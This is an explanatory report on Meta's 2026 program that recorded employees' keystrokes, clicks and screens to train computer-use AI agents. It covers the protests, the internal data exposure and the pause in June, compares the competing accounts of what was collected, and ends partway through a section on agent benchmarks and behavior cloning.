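# Meta's Pause of Its Employee Computer-Tracking Program for AI Training (June 2026)

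## The program, the leak and the pause in outline

The Model Capability Initiative (MCI) is a Meta program that recorded how the company's US employees used their work computers. It collected mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen, which Meta wanted to use to train AI systems to operate computers on their own. Meta announced the program in April 2026 and at first let nobody opt out. Employees protested, and more than a thousand signed a petition. In early June, Meta allowed short breaks from the recording. On 18 June, it discovered that some of the collected data, including private conversations, was accessible to more of its staff than it had intended. Meta paused the program on 22 June, the same day an engineer sent out a security notice about the exposure. By mid-September, it had neither restarted nor cancelled MCI.

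### Timeline

- 21 April 2026: A staff AI research scientist announced MCI in an internal channel of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group that builds the company's AI models. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) made the memo public the same day.
- 30 April: At an all-hands meeting Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the program on the ground that AI models learn from watching capable people work. The audio leaked in May, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. DIGIT, a technology news site, puts the meeting itself in May, perhaps for that reason.
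- 12 May: Employees left flyers against the tracking in several US offices and asked colleagues to sign the petition, as Paul (2026), in *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*, reported for Reuters.
- 20 May: Meta began laying off about 8,000 people. The first emails went out in Singapore at four in the morning, according to a New York Times story that ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).
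- 2 June: Meta told staff that they could stop the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The BBC saw the memo, and Boing Boing's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) summarized its report.
- 18 June: Meta discovered the exposure and dealt with it within four hours, but the fix did not hold. This is the account that Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research, later gave to staff. Slashdot's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes it from WIRED.
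- 22 June: A Meta engineer issued the security notice, which referred to 45,000 database tables. Meta then paused MCI. It gave the news to a reporter first and to its own employees several hours later, and some of them were puzzled in between to find the tool still running on their laptops.
- September: MCI was still suspended. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the program came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider.

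Meta paused the program a little under nine weeks after announcing it. Its concessions in June came about two weeks before it discovered that the data was exposed, so they were a response to the protest. Meta paused the program only after that discovery, and gave its investigation of the exposure as the reason.

*Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026), the Business Insider story that broke the news of the pause, calls the event an internal leak. The data was open to people inside Meta who should not have had access to it. Neither Business Insider nor WIRED reported that any of it left the company, and Meta said it had no indication that its employees had improperly accessed it. The failure was much smaller than publication on the open internet would have been, but it was not trivial. Meta had about 78,000 employees before the May layoffs,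 so "anyone inside the company" meant something like 70,000 people. heise online's *After protests* also reported that Meta, in its memo on the June concessions, had told staff that strict controls limited access to the raw data to a few engineers.

Internal memos and the audio of the April meeting did leak in the ordinary sense, since employees passed them to reporters.

### What Meta wanted the recordings for

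A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. While a chatbot might explain how to file an expense claim, a computer-use agent files it. The agent receives the instruction and an image of the screen, then produces a single action, such as clicking a certain spot or typing a line of text. The computer carries out the action and returns a new image of the screen, and the cycle repeats until the claim is filed or the agent gets stuck. Such agents appeal to companies because they can be used with many different programs. Plenty of office software has a poor interface for exchanging data directly with other programs, or none, but nearly all of it has a screen that a person can use.

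When Meta announced MCI, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity had recently released agents that could take over a user's computer or web browser, according to Ars Technica. In the publication's first tests, some of these agents carried out a surprising number of plain-language commands but were unreliable on long automated tasks. Meta said in its announcement that its models still had difficulty choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

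A language model that can write a working program can still fumble a dropdown menu. The usual explanation is a shortage of examples. Language models learn from text, and the internet holds enormous quantities of text and computer code but very little record of the clicks and keystrokes people make while using software. A finished expense claim, for example, shows the amount and the category, but not the menu the employee opened, the wrong entry she picked first, or the key she pressed to jump to the next field. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, said in 2024, when he still ran the data-labeling company Scale AI, that "there's no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes the remark and treats MCI as one attempt to fill the gap.

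A recording of someone at work pairs each screen with the action the person took on it, which the finished document does not show. AI researchers call such a recording a demonstration. With enough demonstrations, developers can train a model to predict what the person did next, hoping it will then choose sensible actions on screens that were not in its training data.

Companies can also buy this kind of data. Scale AI built its business on contractors who produce it, and Meta paid more than $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Roytburg (2026) noted in the Fortune article *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that OpenAI had reportedly asked contractors in January 2026 to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. Those files contain the finished work but not the steps that led to it. A company that records its own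 staff gets those steps, on real tasks, from people already on the payroll. According to the Meta memo, employees could help the models "simply by doing their daily work".

The same feature made it hard to limit what the program collected. An employee's daily work includes other people's messages and some of her own private business, whereas a contractor recording a set task captures little beyond that task.

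Meta described the program's purpose differently to the public and to its employees. Publicly, it described agents that help people with everyday tasks on their computers. The day before the announcement, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had written to employees about work inside Meta, describing a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" and employees direct them, review them and help them improve. Bosworth's memo did not explain how Meta would train the agents, but a company spokesman, Andy Stone, acknowledged to Reuters that the MCI data would be among the inputs. The two purposes are compatible, since an agent that can fill in a form for a customer can fill one in for Meta, but employees would be more likely to notice the one that concerned their own jobs.

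### Layoffs, the "draft" and Zuckerberg's memo

Two days after the MCI announcement, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 10% of its workforce, some 8,000 people, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, NPR). But in April it also raised its forecast of capital spending for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion, much of it for AI. That was more than double what it spent in 2025.

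Meta reassigned many of the employees who kept their jobs. On 18 May the head of human resources, Janelle Gale, announced that 7,000 employees would move into several new groups working on AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). One unit, Applied AI, drew most of the anger. Meta had created it in March to improve its models' coding and to build agents that could do most of the work on future products. By June it had roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers. TechCrunch's *Meta’s months-old AI unit is a soul-crushing gulag* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED investigation, says that employees had to join or quit, that many called themselves draftees, and that they were assigned to write puzzles and coding problems for training AI models.

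The published figures for these transfers differ in date and scope. The New York Times put the Applied AI team at around 2,000 people on 20 May, and the later figure of 6,500 is for the same unit after it had grown. The 7,000 in Gale's memo were spread over several groups. The 6,500 and the 7,000 probably overlap heavily, so adding them together would be a mistake.

The draft and MCI were separate measures. MCI recorded people while they did their usual jobs, whereas the draftees left their usual jobs to produce training problems by hand. But four employees told the Times that the Applied AI team would use the tracking data to create AI tools. Meta also told staff that anyone who joined the team would be safe from the layoffs. In May 2026, an engineer at Meta could be recorded to help a team she might have to join, while one in ten of her colleagues was losing a job. This makes it hard to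 separate reactions to MCI from reactions to the draft and the layoffs.

On 12 June Zuckerberg conceded in a memo to staff that the reorganization had gone wrong in places. "We've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more," he wrote, according to Paul and Babu (2026), who saw the memo for Reuters and reported it in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*. He said that Meta would try to find new roles for employees it had reassigned to train AI models, and repeated that it expected no more company-wide layoffs that year. He also planned to cut back on giving managers very large teams. Applied AI reportedly had up to 50 people per manager. The admission that Paul and Babu describe concerns the transformation of the workforce. Their account does not mention the tracking, so it doesn't show that the memo was also an apology for MCI.

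Later in June Meta told the draftees that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help train models. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026), a newsletter article dated 25 June, quotes the phrase from a memo that Business Insider obtained. So within about a week Meta had paused one compulsory way of getting training data from its employees and made the other voluntary.

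### The evidence and its limits

Almost all of the internal documents in this story are known only through reporters who saw them. Reuters read the April memos, Business Insider worked from screenshots, and WIRED viewed the security notice and related documents and spoke to three current employees who knew about the problem. Exceptions include the layoff memo, which Bloomberg published, but outside readers mostly have only the sentences that journalists chose to quote. This matters for a memo about safeguards, because an unquoted qualification could change its meaning.

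Other material comes from recordings of staff meetings, the petition and flyers, and interviews with employees. Most of those employees spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation or had no permission to talk. Meta's spokesmen spoke on the record, but their assurances about safeguards are hard to test because the systems are inside the company. Anyone can look up the law on workplace monitoring, the experiments on training agents and the academic studies of monitored workers, but these sources don't directly cover what happened at Meta.

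The central facts are nevertheless well supported. On 22 June, Rollet and Dixit and WIRED each reported, from documents they had seen, that the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data. Meta confirmed to both outlets that an incident had occurred. The count of 45,000 tables is less well supported because it comes only from the security notice.

The articles provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Fortune's story of 21 April and the one in Ars Technica both rely on the Reuters report of the same memo. Platformer also started from that report but added its own interviews and screenshots of internal discussions, so it is stronger evidence. Retelling also introduces small errors. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* calls the program the "Model Compatibility Initiative", and the sites that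 copied the story repeated the name. WIRED's own report on the exposure, Reuters and Business Insider all use "Capability" instead of "Compatibility". Business Insider had to correct its first description of Meta's scale for grading incidents, on which 0 is the most severe.

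## What the software recorded, according to memos and log files

Meta first described the collection in two memos, a day apart, that differed considerably in scope. On 20 April Bosworth told employees that the company would step up its internal data collection as part of an effort it had renamed the Agent Transformation Accelerator. He promised to be "rigorous" about gathering data on "all the types of interactions we have as we go about our work", according to Reuters. He also wanted agents to detect where a person had felt the need to step in, so that the agents would do better the next time. The MCI memo of 21 April mentioned only helping models with things like dropdown menus.

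An employee who read only the MCI memo could reasonably have expected a small project about menus, but one who had also read Bosworth's memo had less reason to. Whether the later complaint that Meta collected more than it had announced is right depends partly on which memo one starts from.

### Machines, apps and inputs

The software probably never ran on all of Meta's US employees' computers. In June, heise online reported that some employees kept ignoring the required consent request and others found ways to disable the software in their device settings.

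The software was supposed to run only in approved apps and websites, which the April memo described as work-related. Meta later shared the list with its staff, and it included Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia. It had more than 200 entries, according to a 29 May Reuters story by Paul and Sterling, and Meta spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed the approximate number.

A list like this can exclude a whole site or program, such as a banking site or a game, but it can't separate private from professional use of the same one. People use LinkedIn, for example, both to look up business contacts and to look for another job. In April, employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing information about their health or finances from Gmail. Bosworth replied that Gmail was "an approved context" and that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer", according to screenshots that Platformer obtained.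 His advice suggests that the software couldn't tell a private inbox from a work one.

Within the approved programs, Meta collected mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Because a keystroke record lists the keys in the order an employee pressed them, anyone who reads it can reconstruct what they typed, including a sentence they deleted before sending.

The software took snapshots "for context", Paul and Horwitz wrote in a shorter version of the Reuters story. A click on its own is only a pair of coordinates, so a model can't learn anything from it without some way of knowing what was at that spot on the screen, such as a menu.

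The software also captured messages from people who had never had it on their own computers. In a question-and-answer document for staff, Meta wrote that if an employee outside the US chatted with or emailed an American colleague who had the tool enabled, "that activity would be captured". Meta acknowledged in the same document that the tool would capture the contents of any email or direct message sent to its US staff, wherever the sender was.

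Arnold told Paul and Sterling that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. He added that Meta had notified its non-US employees "in the interest of transparency". His description is consistent with the FAQ, because a company can be interested only in clicks and still collect every message that is open when somebody clicks. An employee worried about her messages would also need to know what Meta collects.

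### A two-minute expense claim as a set of records

The records below are invented. They show what two minutes of ordinary work might produce if the software collected the inputs Meta announced in April. An employee in California is claiming a taxi fare. She is also talking to a colleague in Dublin in a chat window next to the expense form.

| Time | Record | What an agent could learn | What it reveals about a person |
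|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Snapshot: empty expense form on the left, chat window on the right | What the form looks like at the start | The colleague's name and his last few messages |
| 10:02:06 | Click on the "Category" menu | Which control to open first | Very little |
| 10:02:09 | Click on "Meals" | A plausible wrong choice | Very little |
| 10:02:13 | Click on the menu again, then the keys T and Enter, which select "Taxi" | How to correct the mistake, and a keyboard shortcut | Very little |
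| 10:02:24 | Keys 4, 2, point, 8, 0, then Tab | How to enter an amount and jump to the next field | The price of a taxi ride |
| 10:02:40 | Click on an email that contains the receipt, then Command-C | Where to find the receipt number | That she opened her email |
| 10:02:52 | Click on the form, then Command-V | How to carry information from one program to another | Very little |
| 10:03:05 | Snapshot: form almost complete; in the chat, the colleague has just mentioned a cancer diagnosis and asked her to keep it to herself | What the form looks like before submission | The colleague's health |
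| 10:03:12 to 10:03:35 | Keys: a reply about her mother's illness, which she deletes, then a shorter reply | Almost nothing about expense claims | Her mother's health, in words she decided not to send |
| 10:03:44 | Click on "Submit" | The last step | Very little |
| 10:03:50 | Snapshot: confirmation page, with the chat still open | That the claim went through | The diagnosis and the reply |

Most of the records that would help an agent file expenses are dull. The correction at 10:02:13 is probably the most valuable, since the finished claim doesn't show it. Her reply to the colleague is extremely private, and an agent would learn almost nothing about the task from it. If all records were like these two, Meta could have deleted the private ones without losing much useful training data.

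The snapshot at 10:03:05 is harder to deal with because it shows both the form and the diagnosis. Taking the chat program off the approved list would keep her typed reply out of the records, but the diagnosis would still be in the image unless the software also blanked out that part of the screen. Meta's FAQ answer about chats with colleagues abroad indicates that chat was on the list.

The example also shows why "occasional" snapshots are not well suited to training a model. She takes half a dozen steps between the first image and the second. To learn from the correction, a model needs to know what the open menu looked like at 10:02:13, but no image shows it. A developer could fill the gap by taking snapshots more often or by recording the text and position of each button she clicks, but either would mean collecting more data. Reuters did not report how often the software took snapshots,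 so it is unclear how Meta dealt with this.

### Safeguards, from collection to use

Meta gave its assurances piecemeal between April and June, in memos, replies to employees and statements by spokesmen. They apply to different stages between collecting the data and training a model, and few apply to collection itself.

Besides the approved list, the main limit on collection was Meta's assurance that the tool would not read files or attachments. Meta gave this assurance in a follow-up memo on 21 April, the day of the announcement, acknowledging "a lot of concern about this," according to Heath (2026), in *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements*. In the expense example, this limit would stop the software from opening a receipt attached to an email, but it would not obviously stop a snapshot from showing the receipt once the employee had opened it.

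In June, when Meta introduced the 30-minute pause, it told staff that it would summarize their activities instead of recording the exact words they entered, heise online reported. Under such a rule, the keystrokes at 10:03:12 might become a note that she had written a reply in the chat. This would be a real improvement, but it also suggests that Meta had been recording the exact words until then. In the same memo, Meta spoke of limiting access to the raw data to a few engineers, so some raw data evidently still existed. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the software made the summaries on the laptop or Meta made them later from complete recordings.

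The April memo promised "very tight access control" over the raw data, according to Heath. WIRED reported that Bosworth told worried employees the program was "tightly controlled" and used the same protection standards, storage systems and access controls as Meta's other sensitive datasets. The value of this reassurance depended on those systems, which employees had no way to inspect.

Meta also wrote in the staff FAQ that it would keep the data "dissociated" from information identifying the employee, and that nobody could therefore look up or delete a particular person's records. This presumably meant storing each recording without a name or employee number. That would make it harder for a manager to pull up one engineer's keystrokes, but it would also prevent the engineer from having Meta erase a recording of her filling in a medical form.

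After dissociation, the remaining content can still identify a person. The snapshots in the example show the colleague's name at the top of the chat, and many programs display the user's own name in a corner of the screen, so someone with access to the images could work out whose they were without an employee number. Meta could reduce this risk by also removing names from the images, but the FAQ answers that Paul and Sterling reported don't describe such a step.

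Meta also planned to mask screen content during training so that the model could not memorize it, according to Heath. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so without masking, a model trained on the example might conceivably repeat the colleague's diagnosis to a stranger. Even with masking, the unmasked original stays in storage until somebody deletes it.

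Stone told Reuters in April that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. He also mentioned safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not say which types of data Meta would exclude.

Some employees believed that Meta had promised more. After the exposure in June, one wrote that staff had been told Meta would use the data only "after aggressive filtering", according to TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*. The employee had looked at personal tax and medical information on a work computer and believed that thousands of others had too. The phrase is the employee's recollection, not a quotation from a memo. It is consistent with the masking Meta had described if "filtering" means a step before training, but not if the employee understood it to mean that Meta would never store sensitive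 material.

Meta cited internal reviews to support its assurances. When an employee asked Bosworth in April what kind of privacy review the project had undergone, he answered, "the usual kind?" Kasriel wrote in his June memo that the protections had gone through "several layers of risk review", according to *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026). In these statements, neither man said what the reviewers examined or what they required Meta to change.

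The promises about training are also hard to judge. As of mid-September, Meta had not said how it used the data or whether it trained any models on it, according to Business Standard.

### An employee's analysis of the log files

A log file, which a program writes as it runs, can show what the software did on a particular machine, whereas a memo describes what the company intends. By late May, a Meta employee had analyzed MCI's log files in detail with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and shared her findings in an internal post. Colleagues replicated the analysis, according to Paul and Sterling.

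She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to data security software already running on employees' computers. Companies commonly install such software to detect confidential material leaving the company, which requires broad access to activity on a computer. She wrote that the connection gave MCI access to employees' code changes, the times their computers went to sleep and woke up, the web addresses they visited, and anything they copied and pasted. She also found that MCI stored this information unencrypted, which made it less secure.

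Her findings would add a lot to the record of the expense claim. Under Meta's April description, the software records that the employee pressed Command-C at 10:02:40. With access to the clipboard, it would also record the text she copied, a receipt number. If she had copied a password from a password manager to log in to the expense system, it would record that too. The web addresses would show which pages she went through to reach the form and which article she had been reading before she started.

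Some of this data is clearly useful for training. An agent that carries information between programs has to learn what to copy as well as when to press the keys, and code changes can help train a model that writes software. Sleep and wake times are less useful, though they could help separate one stretch of work from the next. They also show fairly well when a person starts work, takes breaks and stops for the day. An employer could easily use that in an appraisal, so if the analysis was right, employees were relying more heavily on Stone's promise than the April memo suggested.

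Code changes would also make it easier to link the data to individual employees. Code management systems normally store the author's name with each change, so anyone able to match a recorded change to Meta's code history could find out who made it, even if the recording carried no name.

The employee argued that with this volume of data Meta could build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". She contrasted an AI that clicks a dropdown menu for someone with one that knows which menu to open, what to select, where to paste the result and what to do next. The first is roughly what the MCI memo described. The second is close to the future described in Bosworth's memo, where agents do most of the work, which makes her conclusion about Meta's ambitions more plausible. She went beyond the memos in her claim about how much data Meta was already collecting to get there.

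Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and declined to address questions about its specific claims. Two other employees told Reuters that the post later disappeared, and Arnold would not say whether Meta had removed it.

His denial is too general to weigh easily. He may have meant that MCI never collected clipboard contents, or equally that it did but the employee was wrong about the "complete behavioral model". Meta's silence on the specifics counts somewhat in the employee's favor, because if Meta could have rebutted the clipboard claim, doing so would have been an easy way to embarrass its critic. But the silence doesn't settle the question, since Meta might have preferred not to discuss the details of its security software in public, which is a common and fairly sensible policy.

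At least part of what she found could also have an innocent explanation. If MCI and the security software shared a component, they might also have shared log files. Clipboard entries in those files could then have come from the security software's normal operation and never have reached the data Meta gathered for training. An AI model or a person reading a long technical log could easily mistake those entries for training data.

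The replications make it unlikely that Claude invented the entries or that one laptop had an unusual setup. They do less to rule out a shared misreading, particularly if the colleagues asked the same AI model similar questions about the same files. Reuters did not report how the colleagues replicated the findings.

Paul and Sterling attributed the claim about unencrypted storage to the employee and printed Meta's denial. TechRadar's June summary of their reporting attributed the claim to Reuters itself, which made the analysis sound firmer than it was. The exposure that month doesn't confirm the claim, because Bosworth traced that incident to wrongly set access permissions, which are separate from encryption.

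### Home internet and battery life

In internal posts that Paul and Sterling saw, employees complained that MCI was driving up their data use at home, in some cases using up a month's quota within days.

A rough calculation shows why this is surprising. Suppose the software records 60 pointer positions a second, at 50 bytes each, and an employee presses 20,000 keys a day, at 100 bytes each. That produces less than 100 megabytes in an eight-hour day. A one-megabyte screenshot every minute adds 480 megabytes. The total for five days is just under three gigabytes, which even a small home internet plan would cover.

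The software would have to send about one such image every three seconds to use up a 50-gigabyte quota in five working days. Using up a one-terabyte quota, which is 20 times as large, in the same time would take about seven images a second, which is closer to video than to occasional snapshots.

The sizes in this calculation are assumptions, and Reuters gave no figure for the quotas. Heavy data use would not necessarily mean constant filming, since the software might have sent uncompressed images or repeated failed uploads, and some employees may have blamed it for traffic from other sources. Still, if the posts were accurate, either the snapshots were far more frequent than "occasional" suggests or the software used far more data than it needed. Meta could have resolved this by disclosing how much data the tool was taking in, but Arnold declined to answer detailed questions about it.

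In the memo of 2 June, Kasriel announced "several optimizations" to reduce the software's effect on battery life. Heise online, citing The Information, reported that Meta also extended its exemptions to people who feared bandwidth problems when working from home or had limited access to power while working in the field. Meta did not accept that it was collecting more than it should, and Kasriel wrote that the company remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch".

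### The three accounts side by side

The table compares Meta's April description with what the company later told staff and what the employee found in the logs. Paul and Sterling's story of 29 May made both later accounts public.

| | April memos and statements | Staff FAQ and app list | Log-file analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes, occasional snapshots | Contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff | Code changes, sleep and wake cycles, web addresses, clipboard contents |
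| Reach | Work-related apps and sites on US employees' computers | More than 200 apps and sites; messages from colleagues abroad | Additional access through existing data security software |
| Protection | No use in appraisals; masking during training; tight access control | Data "dissociated" from identifying information; no lookup or deletion for individuals | Unencrypted storage |
| Meta's position | Its own account | Its own account | "Fundamentally inaccurate" |

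The accounts conflict less than the dispute around them suggests. Meta announced in April that it would record keystrokes and images of the screen, which implied that it would capture messages, including those from abroad. The FAQ made this explicit. The log analysis also reported the recording of clipboard contents and sleep cycles, which nobody could have inferred from the April memo.

The April documents are good evidence of what Meta told its employees and when. They are also good evidence that Meta collected the four inputs, since a company has little reason to announce unpopular surveillance it isn't carrying out. They are much weaker evidence for the safeguards, because Meta had good reason to describe those favorably and wrote the descriptions when the program had barely begun.

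The FAQ's statement that the tool collected messages deserves more trust than most corporate statements, because Meta would not have made an admission that would annoy its staff and interest European regulators unless it were true. But the FAQ can't show how many messages Meta collected or how thoroughly it dissociated them.

Only the log analysis was based on the software's behavior, so in principle it is the best evidence of the three about what happened on an employee's computer. But outsiders have only a news agency's summary of a post that has since disappeared, and neither the log files nor the employee's questions to Claude are public. Even a correct reading of the files on a laptop would not show what Meta kept on its servers or fed into a model.

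The June security notice concerned data that Meta had already stored, so it offers a partial check on what the software recorded. It listed "private conversations" among the exposed material, which supports the FAQ. The categories that WIRED quoted from the notice do not include clipboard contents, web addresses or sleep cycles, so the employee's analysis and its replications remain the only public evidence for those.

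## Zuckerberg's argument for learning from staff, and the experiments that bear on it

In its April memos, Meta explained what it would record but gave little reason for recording its own employees in particular. Zuckerberg gave a reason at the all-hands meeting on 30 April, and part of his answer became public less than three weeks later.

### The leaked recording

More Perfect Union, a labor-focused media organization, posted audio from the meeting on X on 19 May, the day before the layoffs began. The post was about six minutes of sound over a still image, according to King of Computer Media's *On the same day Meta announced it would lay off 8,000 employees* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site. All-hands meetings usually last longer, so the public probably heard one answer and little else from the meeting.

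By the same account, employees had asked why Meta hadn't told them more about the program. Zuckerberg replied that it would not have been strategically wise to share every detail. He also called the program a hypothesis, to some extent, and said Meta would stop if it didn't work and do more if it did. The site's English page translates these remarks back from Chinese, so the gist is more reliable than the wording.

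Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, also quoted Zuckerberg as saying that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things." He thought the average intelligence of Meta's employees was significantly higher than that of "the average set of people that you can get to do tasks". IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* took this as a comparison with outside contractors, which is the natural reading.

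Zuckerberg gave programming as an example. He expected that if Meta's employees were to "build tools or solve tasks that help teach the model how to code", its models would improve at coding much faster than those of competitors, who don't have thousands of extremely strong engineers.

He also told employees that "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers, and that Meta was not using the data for surveillance or performance tracking. He said the only purpose was to let the model learn "how smart people use computers to accomplish tasks."

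The audio is very probably genuine, although IBTimes UK reported that Meta had not confirmed this in May, and King of Computer Media warned that somebody might have altered it or generated it with AI. WIRED later relied on it in its reporting, and the assurance about performance matches what Stone had told Reuters nine days before the meeting. Meta also had a strong motive to expose a fake, since the post drew 3.2 million views in a day, just as the layoffs were starting.

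The assurance concerned what people at Meta were doing with the data in April, but it didn't cover who could open the files. In June, Meta told staff that a few engineers had access to the raw data. It would also be unusual to prepare recordings for training without anybody looking at them. In OpenCUA, an academic project described below, people checked every recorded task by hand. Meta may have planned to leave that work to software, but Zuckerberg didn't explain this in the passages the two outlets quoted.

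### The claims inside the argument

The case for MCI, as Zuckerberg and the April memos made it, depends on four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

- Agents lack everyday computer skills.
- Recordings of people using computers can supply those skills.
- Abler people make better recordings.
- People's ordinary work is a better source than tasks they perform for the recording.

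The program makes little sense without the claim about ordinary work, though Zuckerberg did not state that claim in the quoted passages. Meta could have recorded a few hundred employees doing set tasks, but instead it recorded whatever people were doing.

In Zuckerberg's coding example, engineers build tools or solve problems in order to teach a model. These are assigned tasks, roughly like the ones Meta gave the employees it drafted into its Applied AI unit. Even if he was right about the example, it supports using strong engineers in place of contractors but gives no reason to record an engineer's email.

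### How well agents use computers

Meta had reason to worry about its own models in April 2026. Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, fell short in coding and in agentic work (tasks that require a model to act over many steps), though it did well on some health and image tests, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The field as a whole was further along. Researchers commonly measure agents with OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks on a desktop computer running Ubuntu, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. A script checks the result. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) lists 2025 scores for the best commercial agents, ranging from 31.4% for OpenAI's agent to 61.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the top system of any kind 90.2%, according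 to the *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) kept by Yutori, a company that builds agents. The AI news site gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4%.

An agent that scores 86% can operate dropdown menus, so the problem described in Meta's April memo no longer applies to the best agents.

Longer jobs are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a successor test in June in which an agent must track information across desktop programs, websites, files and messages over hundreds of steps. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested an agent on it. Agents get partial credit for completing part of a task.

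| Model | Maker | Partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 47.3% |

These scores are from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) as of 3 September and apply to runs of up to 500 steps. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 led the official list in late June, and the best score rose by more than half over the next ten weeks or so. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, less than half the median human time.

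However, partial credit overstates how useful the agents are. Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 77.9% with partial credit, fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard. That gap matters because an employer has little use for a partly correct expense report. It is also more important than a five-point difference between two companies' models, since Steel.dev notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading and that OpenAI used a subset of the tasks.

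Companies have released stronger models since September. In the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

The mistakes agents make on long tasks are different from the ones Meta described in April. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) summarizes the failures on OSWorld 2.0 as problems with following constraints, remembering intermediate information, tracking things the screen doesn't show, and checking the result. Agents can also bypass some menus. The one in *LongHorizon-Harness* could type commands to the operating system as well as click.

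This weakens the original reason for MCI, because leading agents no longer need many examples of people choosing from a menu. A better reason may be that agents could benefit from recordings of people keeping a two-hour job on track.

### Behavior cloning, step by step

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Developers split each recording into steps and attach an instruction stating the goal, such as "claim this taxi fare". The model receives the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screen, and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the action the person took more probable.

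The quantity that training tries to make small is called the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_θ(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, N for the number of recorded actions, I for the instruction, sᵢ for the screen at step i and aᵢ for the person's action at that step. P_θ is the probability the model assigns to that action, and the sum runs over all N actions. A step adds nothing to the loss if that probability is 1, and adds more the lower it is.

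Take three actions from a simple expense claim, with invented probabilities:

| Recorded action | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Category" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Select "Taxi" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Type the amount | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.84 | | 0.23 |

Most of the loss before training comes from the menu choice, so training changes the model most there. The chance that the model gets all three actions right, which is the product of their probabilities, rises from 8% to about 50%. With thousands of recordings, the changes have to help on many screens at once, and developers hope they will also help on screens that aren't in the recordings.

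The formula doesn't measure whether the claim went through or whether the person acted sensibly. If an employee picks "Meals" by mistake and then corrects it to "Taxi", a model learns to pick "Meals". A cloned model copies bad habits as closely as good ones, which is the best theoretical reason for Zuckerberg's interest in able people.

Flawless recordings cause a different problem. If nobody in the data ever opens the wrong menu, the model has no example of how to recover after opening one, so a single mistake can leave it stuck. Small error rates then add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from a mistake finishes a 19-step task about 68% of the time and a 300-step task about 0.2% of the time.

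### What recordings taught the OpenCUA models

Wang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, several other universities and the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI ran one of the most thorough public tests of this kind of training. They built a tool that records people at their own computers and used it to collect AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps each, across more than 140 programs and 190 websites. The people who performed the tasks came from crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, and all signed consent forms.

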